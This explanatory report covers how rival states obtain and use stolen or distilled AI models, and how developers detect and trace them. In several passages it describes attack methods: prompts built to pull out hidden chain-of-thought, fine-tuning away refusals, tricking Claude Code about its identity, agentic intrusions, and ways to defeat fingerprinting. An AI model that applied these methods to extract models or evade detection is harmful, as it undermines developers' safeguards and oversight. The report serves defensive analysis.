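# Intelligence collection on how rival states use stolen or illicitly acquired AI models

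## What is a stolen AI model, and what would its owner want to find out?

Intelligence collection on stolen AI models is the effort to learn whether a rival state has obtained an AI model that someone else built, and what the rival does with it. Both a developer whose model is stolen and the developer's government have reason to try, and the government has spies and intercepts that a company lacks. An AI model is an unusual target compared with the weapons programmes that governments have long watched, because it is a file. A thief can copy it without removing the original, then use the copy in any building with enough computers and electricity.

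### What there is to steal

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works by predicting text. The software splits a question into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those numbers through many rounds of multiplication and addition. This produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights. To train the model, the developer feeds in enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better.

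The weights hold most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an influential study of weight security by the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Yet a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that anyone with unthrottled access to such a file could easily copy it.

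To run the copy, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the rounds of calculation fit together. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. Using a model takes far less computing power than training one. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the amount reportedly spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both figures are rough and old, but they give an idea of how much work a thief skips.

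Whoever has the weights can also keep training them. Fine-tuning means further training on a small, chosen set of examples, which shifts the weights a little. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a state that has stolen the model can use it to undo those refusals or to teach the model the jargon of that state's navy.

Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, though news reports often confuse the two. A company asks many questions of a model it cannot copy, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, but it has its own weights and often a different architecture. The distinction is slightly blurred because queries can also expose parts of the original model. AI Frontiers mentions researchers who extracted whole chunks of an OpenAI model using only queries, though these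 were far from a working copy.

### Four cases that often share one name

"Stolen AI" can mean at least four situations, and they leave the developer with very different views of what the rival is doing.

| Case | What the rival holds | What the developer can still see | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The model itself, to run, alter and copy | Perhaps traces of the theft; nothing of the use | No |
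| Forbidden distillation | A model of its own, trained on the developer's outputs | The questions and answers, if it recognises the accounts behind them | It can close the accounts; the new model stays |
| Access through false accounts | Answers, for as long as the account lasts | The questions and answers | Yes, once it notices |
| Open-weight model used against its licence | The model itself, downloaded like anyone else's copy | Perhaps the download; nothing of the use | Hardly, short of legal action |

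False accounts are the most manageable of these for the developer. The rival never has the model, since every question and answer passes through the developer's computers. The developer can log this traffic, but a log helps only when somebody knows what to look for in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a related incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. However, the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic heard of it through an outside tip.

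With distillation, the developer can see the questions sent to its model but not what happens afterwards, because the new model runs on the rival's machines. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Most of the public evidence on illicit acquisition (here meaning weight theft, forbidden distillation and access through false accounts) concerns distillation. Much of this evidence depends on the developer's logs, so only the rest can apply to stolen weights.

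Open-weight models are the closest public stand-in for stolen ones. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, sometimes under a licence that rules out certain uses. A rival that ignores the licence has the same thing a thief would have. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace than attacks with American models because the companies behind the Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of their products. One of its examples is an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security firm, studied the attackers' tool and found that up to eight AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions) had worked over four days, mapping 21 government systems, breaking into at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not determine which model the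 agents used. Nothing public suggests that it was stolen, but a stolen model could have been just as hard to identify.

Stolen weights are worse than any of this, because the developer has no log of the copy's use, no account to close, and no way to send an update that restores the safeguards. RAND calls unrestricted and unmonitored abuse "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights. Recovering one copy would not solve the problem, since the thief may have made others. A stolen model may also be better than any published one, and nobody may suspect that a rival state has it, whereas everyone knows that a rival can download an open-weight model.

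### Why a state would want one

Cyber operations are the best-documented motive, because states already appear to use other people's models for them. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) describes a suspected state-sponsored campaign of autonomous attacks that the company documented in November 2025. The company has since found the same methods in every class of attacker it investigated. A state with its own copy of a model avoids the risk that the developer will notice the attacks and cut off access, and it can train away the model's refusals before using it.

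A state could also use a stolen model for military analysis. Evaluations by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models could do in the wrong hands, found that models had become useful for surveillance and conventional weapons development. The team also tested open-weight models from Chinese developers, which trailed the most capable models of the time but still showed a worrying ability to identify and target adversaries and to improve weapons. A state that can freely download a model nearly as good has somewhat less reason to steal one, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the gap with the United States. Theft is most useful where the gap is still wide, which probably means models that a developer has not yet released.

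An unreleased model would be most valuable for AI research. If it writes code and runs experiments better than anything the rival has, it would speed up the rival's own laboratories, and that advantage can outlast the stolen model. The weights alone would teach those laboratories less than one might expect about how the developer trained the model, because the file doesn't contain the training methods or data. The thief could also train its own models on the copy's outputs. This is distillation again, but without accounts, fees or limits on the number of questions. The thief would also see the full list of probabilities behind each token, whereas a developer's service may return only the chosen words.

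The last plausible use is finding the model's weaknesses. Someone with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a particular output, then try the altered inputs on the developer's own copy, which its customers rely on. This needs little hardware, so it would be easy to hide.

Selling access to a stolen model is the use that makes the least sense for a state. The developer can offer the same model from larger data centres, probably at a lower price. Worse, a public service would let the developer query the copy and recognise it. That would expose the theft, bring diplomatic consequences, and give every AI company a reason to close whatever security gap the thief had used. Selling access to a disguised version under another name is less far-fetched. This could be the stolen model after heavy fine-tuning, or a new model distilled from it.

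### How well the developers guard their weights

RAND's study drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to seizing the building by military force. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each would probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops most professionals who go after easy targets, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 stops the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, the kind that top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 stops the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it.

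On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its summary in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anthropic disputes the report's description of the assessments. It objects that RAND made them without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

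The objection may be fair, but it matters little here because Anthropic had conceded the main point in August. Faisal quotes the company as placing sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer does better. It is less clear how well a rating of 3 indicates the odds of a theft. RAND's own experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

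None of these accounts describes an actual theft, and as of 6 December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest precedents are leaks. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both appeared on the open internet, where their developers could find them.

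The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. A government that did learn of a theft might also keep quiet to protect its source. An undisclosed theft is therefore easy to imagine, but that is not a reason to believe one has happened.

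### What the owner would want to know

A developer or government that suspects a theft has four questions, and an answer to one often says little about the others.

1. Does the rival hold the model? Signs of a break-in show that somebody got near the file. They do not show that the whole of it left the building, or that the thief can decrypt it.
2. Which version does it hold? A developer may have snapshots from the middle of training, the public release, variants without refusals and an unreleased successor. Losing last year's release is a much smaller matter than losing next year's.
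3. What does the rival use it for? A copy that helps to plan cyberattacks calls for a different response from one that sits in a university laboratory.
4. At what scale? Here hardware sets the limit. A few servers would do for a hunt for weaknesses, while thousands of copies at work on AI research would need a large data centre.

In the Taiwan case, Dream could tell what the attackers had used their model for in that one operation and roughly how much they had used it, but not which model it was. An informant inside a rival's laboratory might know the model's name but not what other ministries do with it.

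Intelligence services sort their methods by where the information comes from. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and computer networks, and might include engineers' discussions of the copy. Human intelligence comes from people, such as recruited sources, defectors and volunteers. Technical intelligence comes from measuring or examining a rival's equipment, facilities and products, including its AI models. Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone can read or buy, such as research papers, patents, tenders and job advertisements. A private company can do open-source work and some technical work, but it should not tap a foreign ministry's telephones. It also starts with the record of what happened on its own machines, which no spy agency has.

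## What do AI companies' own records show?

A developer that sells access to a model records nearly everything a customer does with it, including which account sent each request, where the request came from, how the customer pays, and the text of the prompt and the model's response. These records cannot cover the use of a stolen copy, but the theft may leave traces on the developer's file servers and network equipment.

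### How distillers stand out

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts, but the prompts become suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

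Distillers often want a model's reasoning more than its answers. Many models work through hard problems in text before they reply. Another model can learn a method as well as a result from this text, called the chain of thought, so developers often hide or shorten it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

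CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an American security think tank, sorts the signs into four kinds.

| Sign | What points to distillation | How a distiller can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Near-identical requests in bulk; requests for reasoning steps, or for grades on another model's work | Barely, because the model has to receive the question |
| Identity | Many accounts with the same payment method or similar registration details | Buy accounts from a reseller |
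| Network | An address that does not fit the account's stated country | Route requests through rented servers or home connections |
| Behaviour | Synchronised traffic; a sudden switch to a newly released model | Spread the work over many accounts and mix it with ordinary requests |

Flat-rate subscriptions are priced for one person's use, so heavier use is another clue. In their September 2026 advisory, US agencies recommend comparing usage with the number of subscriptions and flagging new accounts that hit their limit immediately, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). StepFun, a Chinese developer, reportedly ran pools of employee accounts and balanced the load between them.

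Developers can miss even an enormous campaign if they watch accounts one at a time and don't notice which ones belong together. In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day in total, but only about 26 a day per account if all the accounts were active throughout, which is fewer than many programmers send.

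Middlemen can hide a distillation campaign from the model's developer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers turn to "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access to American models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. CNAS found that CloseAI, a reseller, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses. Legitimate cloud services can also hide a campaign. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share questions and answers with Anthropic.

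Stricter detection would also catch innocent customers. Toner (2026) warns in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity. A company that tests models, for instance, sends thousands of similar questions. Neither Anthropic nor Google gave a false positive rate in its disclosure, so outsiders cannot tell how often legitimate customers are flagged.

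### What three companies disclosed in February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning, and the attackers tried to extract the full text by telling it to think in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google did not name the attackers, but attributed such campaigns in general to companies and researchers around the world.

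OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions by using third-party routers that hid where requests came from, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Just Security reports that the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI had begun investigating with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models* adds that OpenAI linked the distillation on its platform largely to China and occasionally to Russia. OpenAI can tell from its logs that its answers reached DeepSeek's staff, but not which model DeepSeek trained on them. Yusuf Mahmood testified that DeepSeek's paper on R1 described using external data, though that phrase could cover many things.

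Anthropic gave the most detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Its evidence included network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched request metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the MiniMax traffic with the company's published product plans, and detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

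The prompts also suggest what DeepSeek wanted Claude's answers for. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as the reward signal for training another model. It also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such subjects.

Anthropic published no addresses, account names or samples of the identifying data, so readers have to trust its "high confidence". It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. Still, it seems safe to believe that Chinese companies distil American models. OpenAI reported similar behaviour by DeepSeek staff on a separate service, and Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the evidence of distillation strong.

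How much the three companies gained is less clear. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even if the three companies split the tokens from the exchanges, each share would be orders of magnitude larger than DeepSeek's set of examples.

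But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, which at Lambert's rate comes to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. MiniMax's share would be well over 100 billion tokens, so CNAS's comparison with R1 holds for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek, which made R1. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, or through accounts that Anthropic missed.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

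In September the US government also publicly accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The accusation came from the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, CISA, which helps to protect American networks, and the FBI, the federal police.

| Company | Period given | American models named | What the data was reportedly for |
|---|---|---|---|
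| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; two Gemini 2.5 previews; four GPT-4 variants; GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b | Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Its AI models, including the Qwen family |
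| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models; five GPT-5 variants | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies write that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker accusation than direction, and SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than "awareness" and describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. The claim of awareness also means less for 2026 than for 2024, because any government that followed the news knew about the practice after the disclosures in February.

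The agencies say little about how they know this. Their detailed accusations against DeepSeek have a single footnote, which cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the company's stated training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Scale is poor evidence for that, because the number of requests does not show how much of a model's ability came from the answers.

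Anthropic's February post had already reported at least two details in the advisory: MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and DeepSeek's requests for written-out reasoning. Both accounts of those events may rest on the same Anthropic logs, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation. The advisory adds that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. These details could also have come from Anthropic's logs.

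The advisory's details about the companies' internal systems are the most likely to have come from sources other than American developers' records. SecureWorld reports that the advisory describes central software that strips identifying data from requests and chooses their route by price. An American developer would mostly see the results of such a system. The agencies might have learned how it works from an intercept or an informant, but also from a reseller or published code.

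### Some of its dates cannot be right

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled all twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when at most three of the twelve existed. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* names GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the leading models of late spring 2025. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until 7 August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September.

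The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the original R1 alongside R1-0528 and V3.1, so "R1" and "V3" could be names for whole families. That would make the claim about V3 possible. V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5, which leaves little time for distillation, but DeepSeek released a finished V3.2 in December 2025, late enough to have used both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. R1-0528 came out in May 2025, too early for either. The stated period would still be wrong. Secret access to the US models before their release could also explain the dates, but the agencies do not allege it.

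The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Again, a later M2 model would fit. Most likely somebody combined a list of models the companies had queried with a list of models they had released, without checking every pair. DeepSeek may well have queried every model on its list, but the claim that this data trained R1 and V3 by mid-2025 is false for at least two of the listed models.

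Another oddity in Moonshot's list is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. Moonshot could download it and collect as many answers as it liked without an OpenAI account, so this entry is not evidence of illicit acquisition. It is also unclear how the agencies knew Moonshot had used the model, because OpenAI would have no record of a copy running on Moonshot's machines. Moonshot may have used it through an American cloud company or routing service that kept logs.

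The same list contains both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and its nickname, "Nano Banana". The agencies may have taken the names from a router's menu, where one model can appear under several labels. This is a guess, but it would explain both the duplicate and gpt-oss-20b.

These errors do not clear the six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published strong evidence against some of them months earlier. But three agencies missed errors that a check of the dates would have caught. That is a reason for caution about the agencies' claims that outsiders cannot check, especially those that connect a set of requests to a particular Chinese model.

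### China's reply, and how much distillation matters

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also dismissed the accusations as unfounded smears. The commerce ministry's statement mostly defends distillation in general and does not address false accounts, resellers or any of the campaigns in the advisory, or mention the dates.

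Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, though she says there is not enough public information to determine how large its role is.

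CNAS, which takes the threat very seriously, explains why it is so hard to tell how much distillation helps Chinese models. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because science and programming skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited computing power into skills that make money.

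On this point, the two people familiar with Chinese developers seem closer to the evidence than the US government does. Usage records show that a great deal of distillation took place, but not that it mattered more than everything else the developers did.

### What a theft of weights leaves behind

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, so stealing them is "non-trivial but possible". A theft of that size can succeed. In spring 2026, hackers took about four terabytes of training data from Mercor, which supplies such data to American developers.

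A developer that monitors outgoing traffic might notice four terabytes leaving in one night. A thief could instead send 50 gigabytes a day for 80 days, which is easier to mistake for backups or customer traffic. A disloyal employee might avoid the network by copying the model to a drive, and the only trace may be an access record showing that he opened a file he was allowed to open.

Investigators work backwards from such traces. File servers can record which account opened which file, network equipment can record how much data went to which address, and laptops can record which drives someone plugged in. With good records, investigators can establish which snapshot of the model left the company, when, by which route and under whose account.

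The publicly known thefts involved secrets other than the models themselves. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking confidential files from Google in 2022 and 2023. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips.

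Companies may not have good records of a theft. Intruders can delete logs, and companies discard old ones. If the thief encrypted the file before sending it, investigators may know how much data left but have to guess what it was. An intruder who has been inside a network for years may also have copied a model before the oldest surviving log begins. CISA (2025) describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers who sought to keep long-term access to networks around the world, though its warning was not about AI developers.

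Google says that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. This is mildly reassuring, but it leaves out attacks that Google missed and attacks by groups it didn't know about. A state would probably assign such a theft to people who are good at hiding both their attacks and their group's existence.

Even an excellent investigation may trace the stolen model no further than a rented server in a third country, where the thief collected the file and wiped the disk. Investigators may be able to link the tools used in the break-in to a known hacking group, and that group to a ministry, but the tools do not show whether the ministry kept the model, gave it to a laboratory or failed to get it running. An identified insider is a better lead, because investigators can follow the insider's messages, travel and money to whoever received the file.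 But the recipient may have passed on copies, and the developer's machines do not record how any of them are used.

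## Can a suspect model's answers show where it came from?

If investigators can trace a stolen file only as far as a rented server, they can instead examine a model that resembles the stolen one. A company in a rival state might release a model that is better than anyone expected, or a new chatbot might answer much as the stolen model does. The original developer can then look for inherent fingerprints, which are measurable traits that a model shares with models derived from it and that nobody added for identification.

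Tracing a suspect model's origin depends mostly on access to weights. An investigator who has both models' weights can usually recognise a copy, even after extensive further training, but text answers alone are much less useful. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for testing a suspect model without access to its weights. The best identified 37% of related models at a false positive rate of 1%, or one false alarm for every hundred unrelated pairs.

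### Copies, distilled models and lookalikes

Two models can resemble each other for innocent reasons. Developers train on many of the same websites, textbooks and programs, so their models learn some of the same patterns. Distilling one model from another or copying its weights also makes the two similar.

| Relation to the original | Do the weights match? | Do the answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights, perhaps fine-tuned since | Yes, though less exactly after more training | Usually, but fine-tuning can change them a lot |
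| Model distilled from the original | No, if it started from other weights | Partly, mostly on the subjects of the distillation |
| Separate model trained on similar data | No | Sometimes |

If a thief distils a stolen copy and releases only the new model, a comparison of weights will find no match.

### Comparing the weights

The obvious test, comparing the two models' weights position by position, is easy to defeat. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which does a small calculation using its own row of weights. If a thief shuffles these units and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the model will answer exactly as before, but its list of weights will look completely different.

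Fine-tuning can also make the comparison unreliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *REEF* on models derived from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. The similarity was 0.9985 for a version fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, but 0.025 for one fine-tuned on 1.8 billion.

REEF, their own method, compares the models' activations, the numbers that a layer produces while the model processes a question. The investigator puts the same 200 questions to both models and records the activations at one layer. For each model, this gives a table with 200 rows and 200 columns, showing how similar every pair of questions looks inside that model. REEF then compares the tables:

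CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

Here X and Y are the two sets of activations. To calculate HSIC, the investigator centres both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The resulting CKA score works much like a correlation coefficient, and it is 1 if the pattern of similarities among the questions is the same in both models. Shuffling the hidden units doesn't change the score, because the tables record only relations between questions.

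At layer 18, models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.9973 on average, while unrelated models averaged 0.2223. One derived model still scored 0.9962 after fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Derived models with many of their weights pruned scored at least 0.9278.

REEF's results for merged models are harder to trust. The paper lists similarities of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991 between FuseChat, a merged model, and its three sources. The same three numbers appear in the same order in the results for pruned models, which looks like a copying mistake.

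Results from independent tests were also weaker. Shao and colleagues ran REEF on 149 versions of small open-weight models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones, and it identified 63% of related models at a false positive rate of 1%. A high average score for related models is not enough to tell them apart from unrelated ones if some unrelated models also score highly.

### How a test of independence works

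*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate how often chance alone would produce a given match if the two models were independent. Independent here means that each model began training from its own set of random weights.

When two models are developed independently, unit 17 in one is no more like unit 17 in the other than like the other's unit 803. Standard training methods treat all units alike, so training does not change this. But if one model began as a copy of the other, its unit 17 will usually still resemble the original's unit 17.

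The investigator measures how well the units match in their actual order, then does the same for 99 random shuffles of the first model's units. If the models are independent, the actual order has a 1% chance of giving the best match of the 100. If it does give the best match, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, is 0.01.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit with the most similar available unit in the other model, check how closely the pairing follows the original order, and combine the results from all layers. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the architecture of Llama's 7-billion-weight version and correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had trained on an additional 750 billion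 tokens. Many of the p-values were too small for the computer to represent.

Researchers trained two nearly identical models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and ran four kinds of test at four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027, below the 0.05 threshold many scientists use for significance, but 16 tests of unrelated models should produce about 0.8 such results by chance. An investigator who screens hundreds of models needs a much stricter threshold.

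A tiny p-value can rule out chance, but it is not the probability that somebody stole the model. It does not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third model that anyone may download. The developer of the suspect model may also have had a licence. A large p-value does not prove innocence, because a thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A distilled model also counts as independent by definition if it began from its own random weights.

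Zhu and colleagues offer a second test, for shuffled models. Two sets of weights inside each layer must keep the same order for the model to work. The test matches the units of the two models once for each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models with different architectures. Its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs.

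These are the best tests for stolen weights, but the investigator needs a copy of the suspect model's weights. That is easy to get if the rival publishes the model, but otherwise someone would have to steal a copy.

### What output probabilities reveal

Some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the text, and these probabilities contain information about the model's internal dimensions. Just before choosing a token, a model summarises the preceding text in a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Its last layer turns this list into a score for each of 32,000 or more tokens. The scores cannot vary freely because so few numbers determine them. With two internal numbers and three tokens, for example, every possible set of scores would lie on a single plane in three-dimensional space.

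Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure the length of the internal list, called the hidden dimension. They sent a model many random prompts, stacked the scores into a table and counted its independent directions. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches the hidden dimension, then stops. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

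For under $20, they also recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, and confirmed that the models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

The hidden dimension alone is a poor fingerprint, because unrelated models can share it. Pythia and one of the OpenAI models both had a hidden dimension of 2,048, though neither came from the other. The position of the plane (or its equivalent in thousands of dimensions) is far more distinctive, because it depends on the weights of the last layer.

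*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes another geometric trace. Modern models rescale the internal list just before the last layer, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer then stretches the sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions, and every set of the model's output probabilities lies on that ellipse. The researchers measured how far outputs were from each model's ellipse and identified which of four open-weight models had produced them, even after copying one model's plane onto another model's outputs.

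But these four models were trained separately. A fine-tuned copy is harder to recognise, because fine-tuning may alter the last layer and move the ellipse. A rival can also withhold the probabilities.

### Recognising a model from its text

Most chatbots return only text, so investigators have to identify the model from patterns in its answers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, trained a classifier on answers from 42 model versions to eight questions. Some of the questions are harmful requests, which different models refuse in different ways, and others mix languages. The classifier identified the right version 95% of the time, even with instructions and settings that were not in its training data.

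Accuracy fell to 81% for models that the classifier had not trained on, even though the researchers had added samples of those models' answers to its reference list. The classifier did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of that model. This confusion is a mistake if the task is to name the exact version, but it would be useful to an investigator looking for stolen models.

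An operator who knows about the method can interfere with it. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced answers that mentioned a model's name or contained a typical refusal, the method's accuracy fell by more than half. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by asking different questions.

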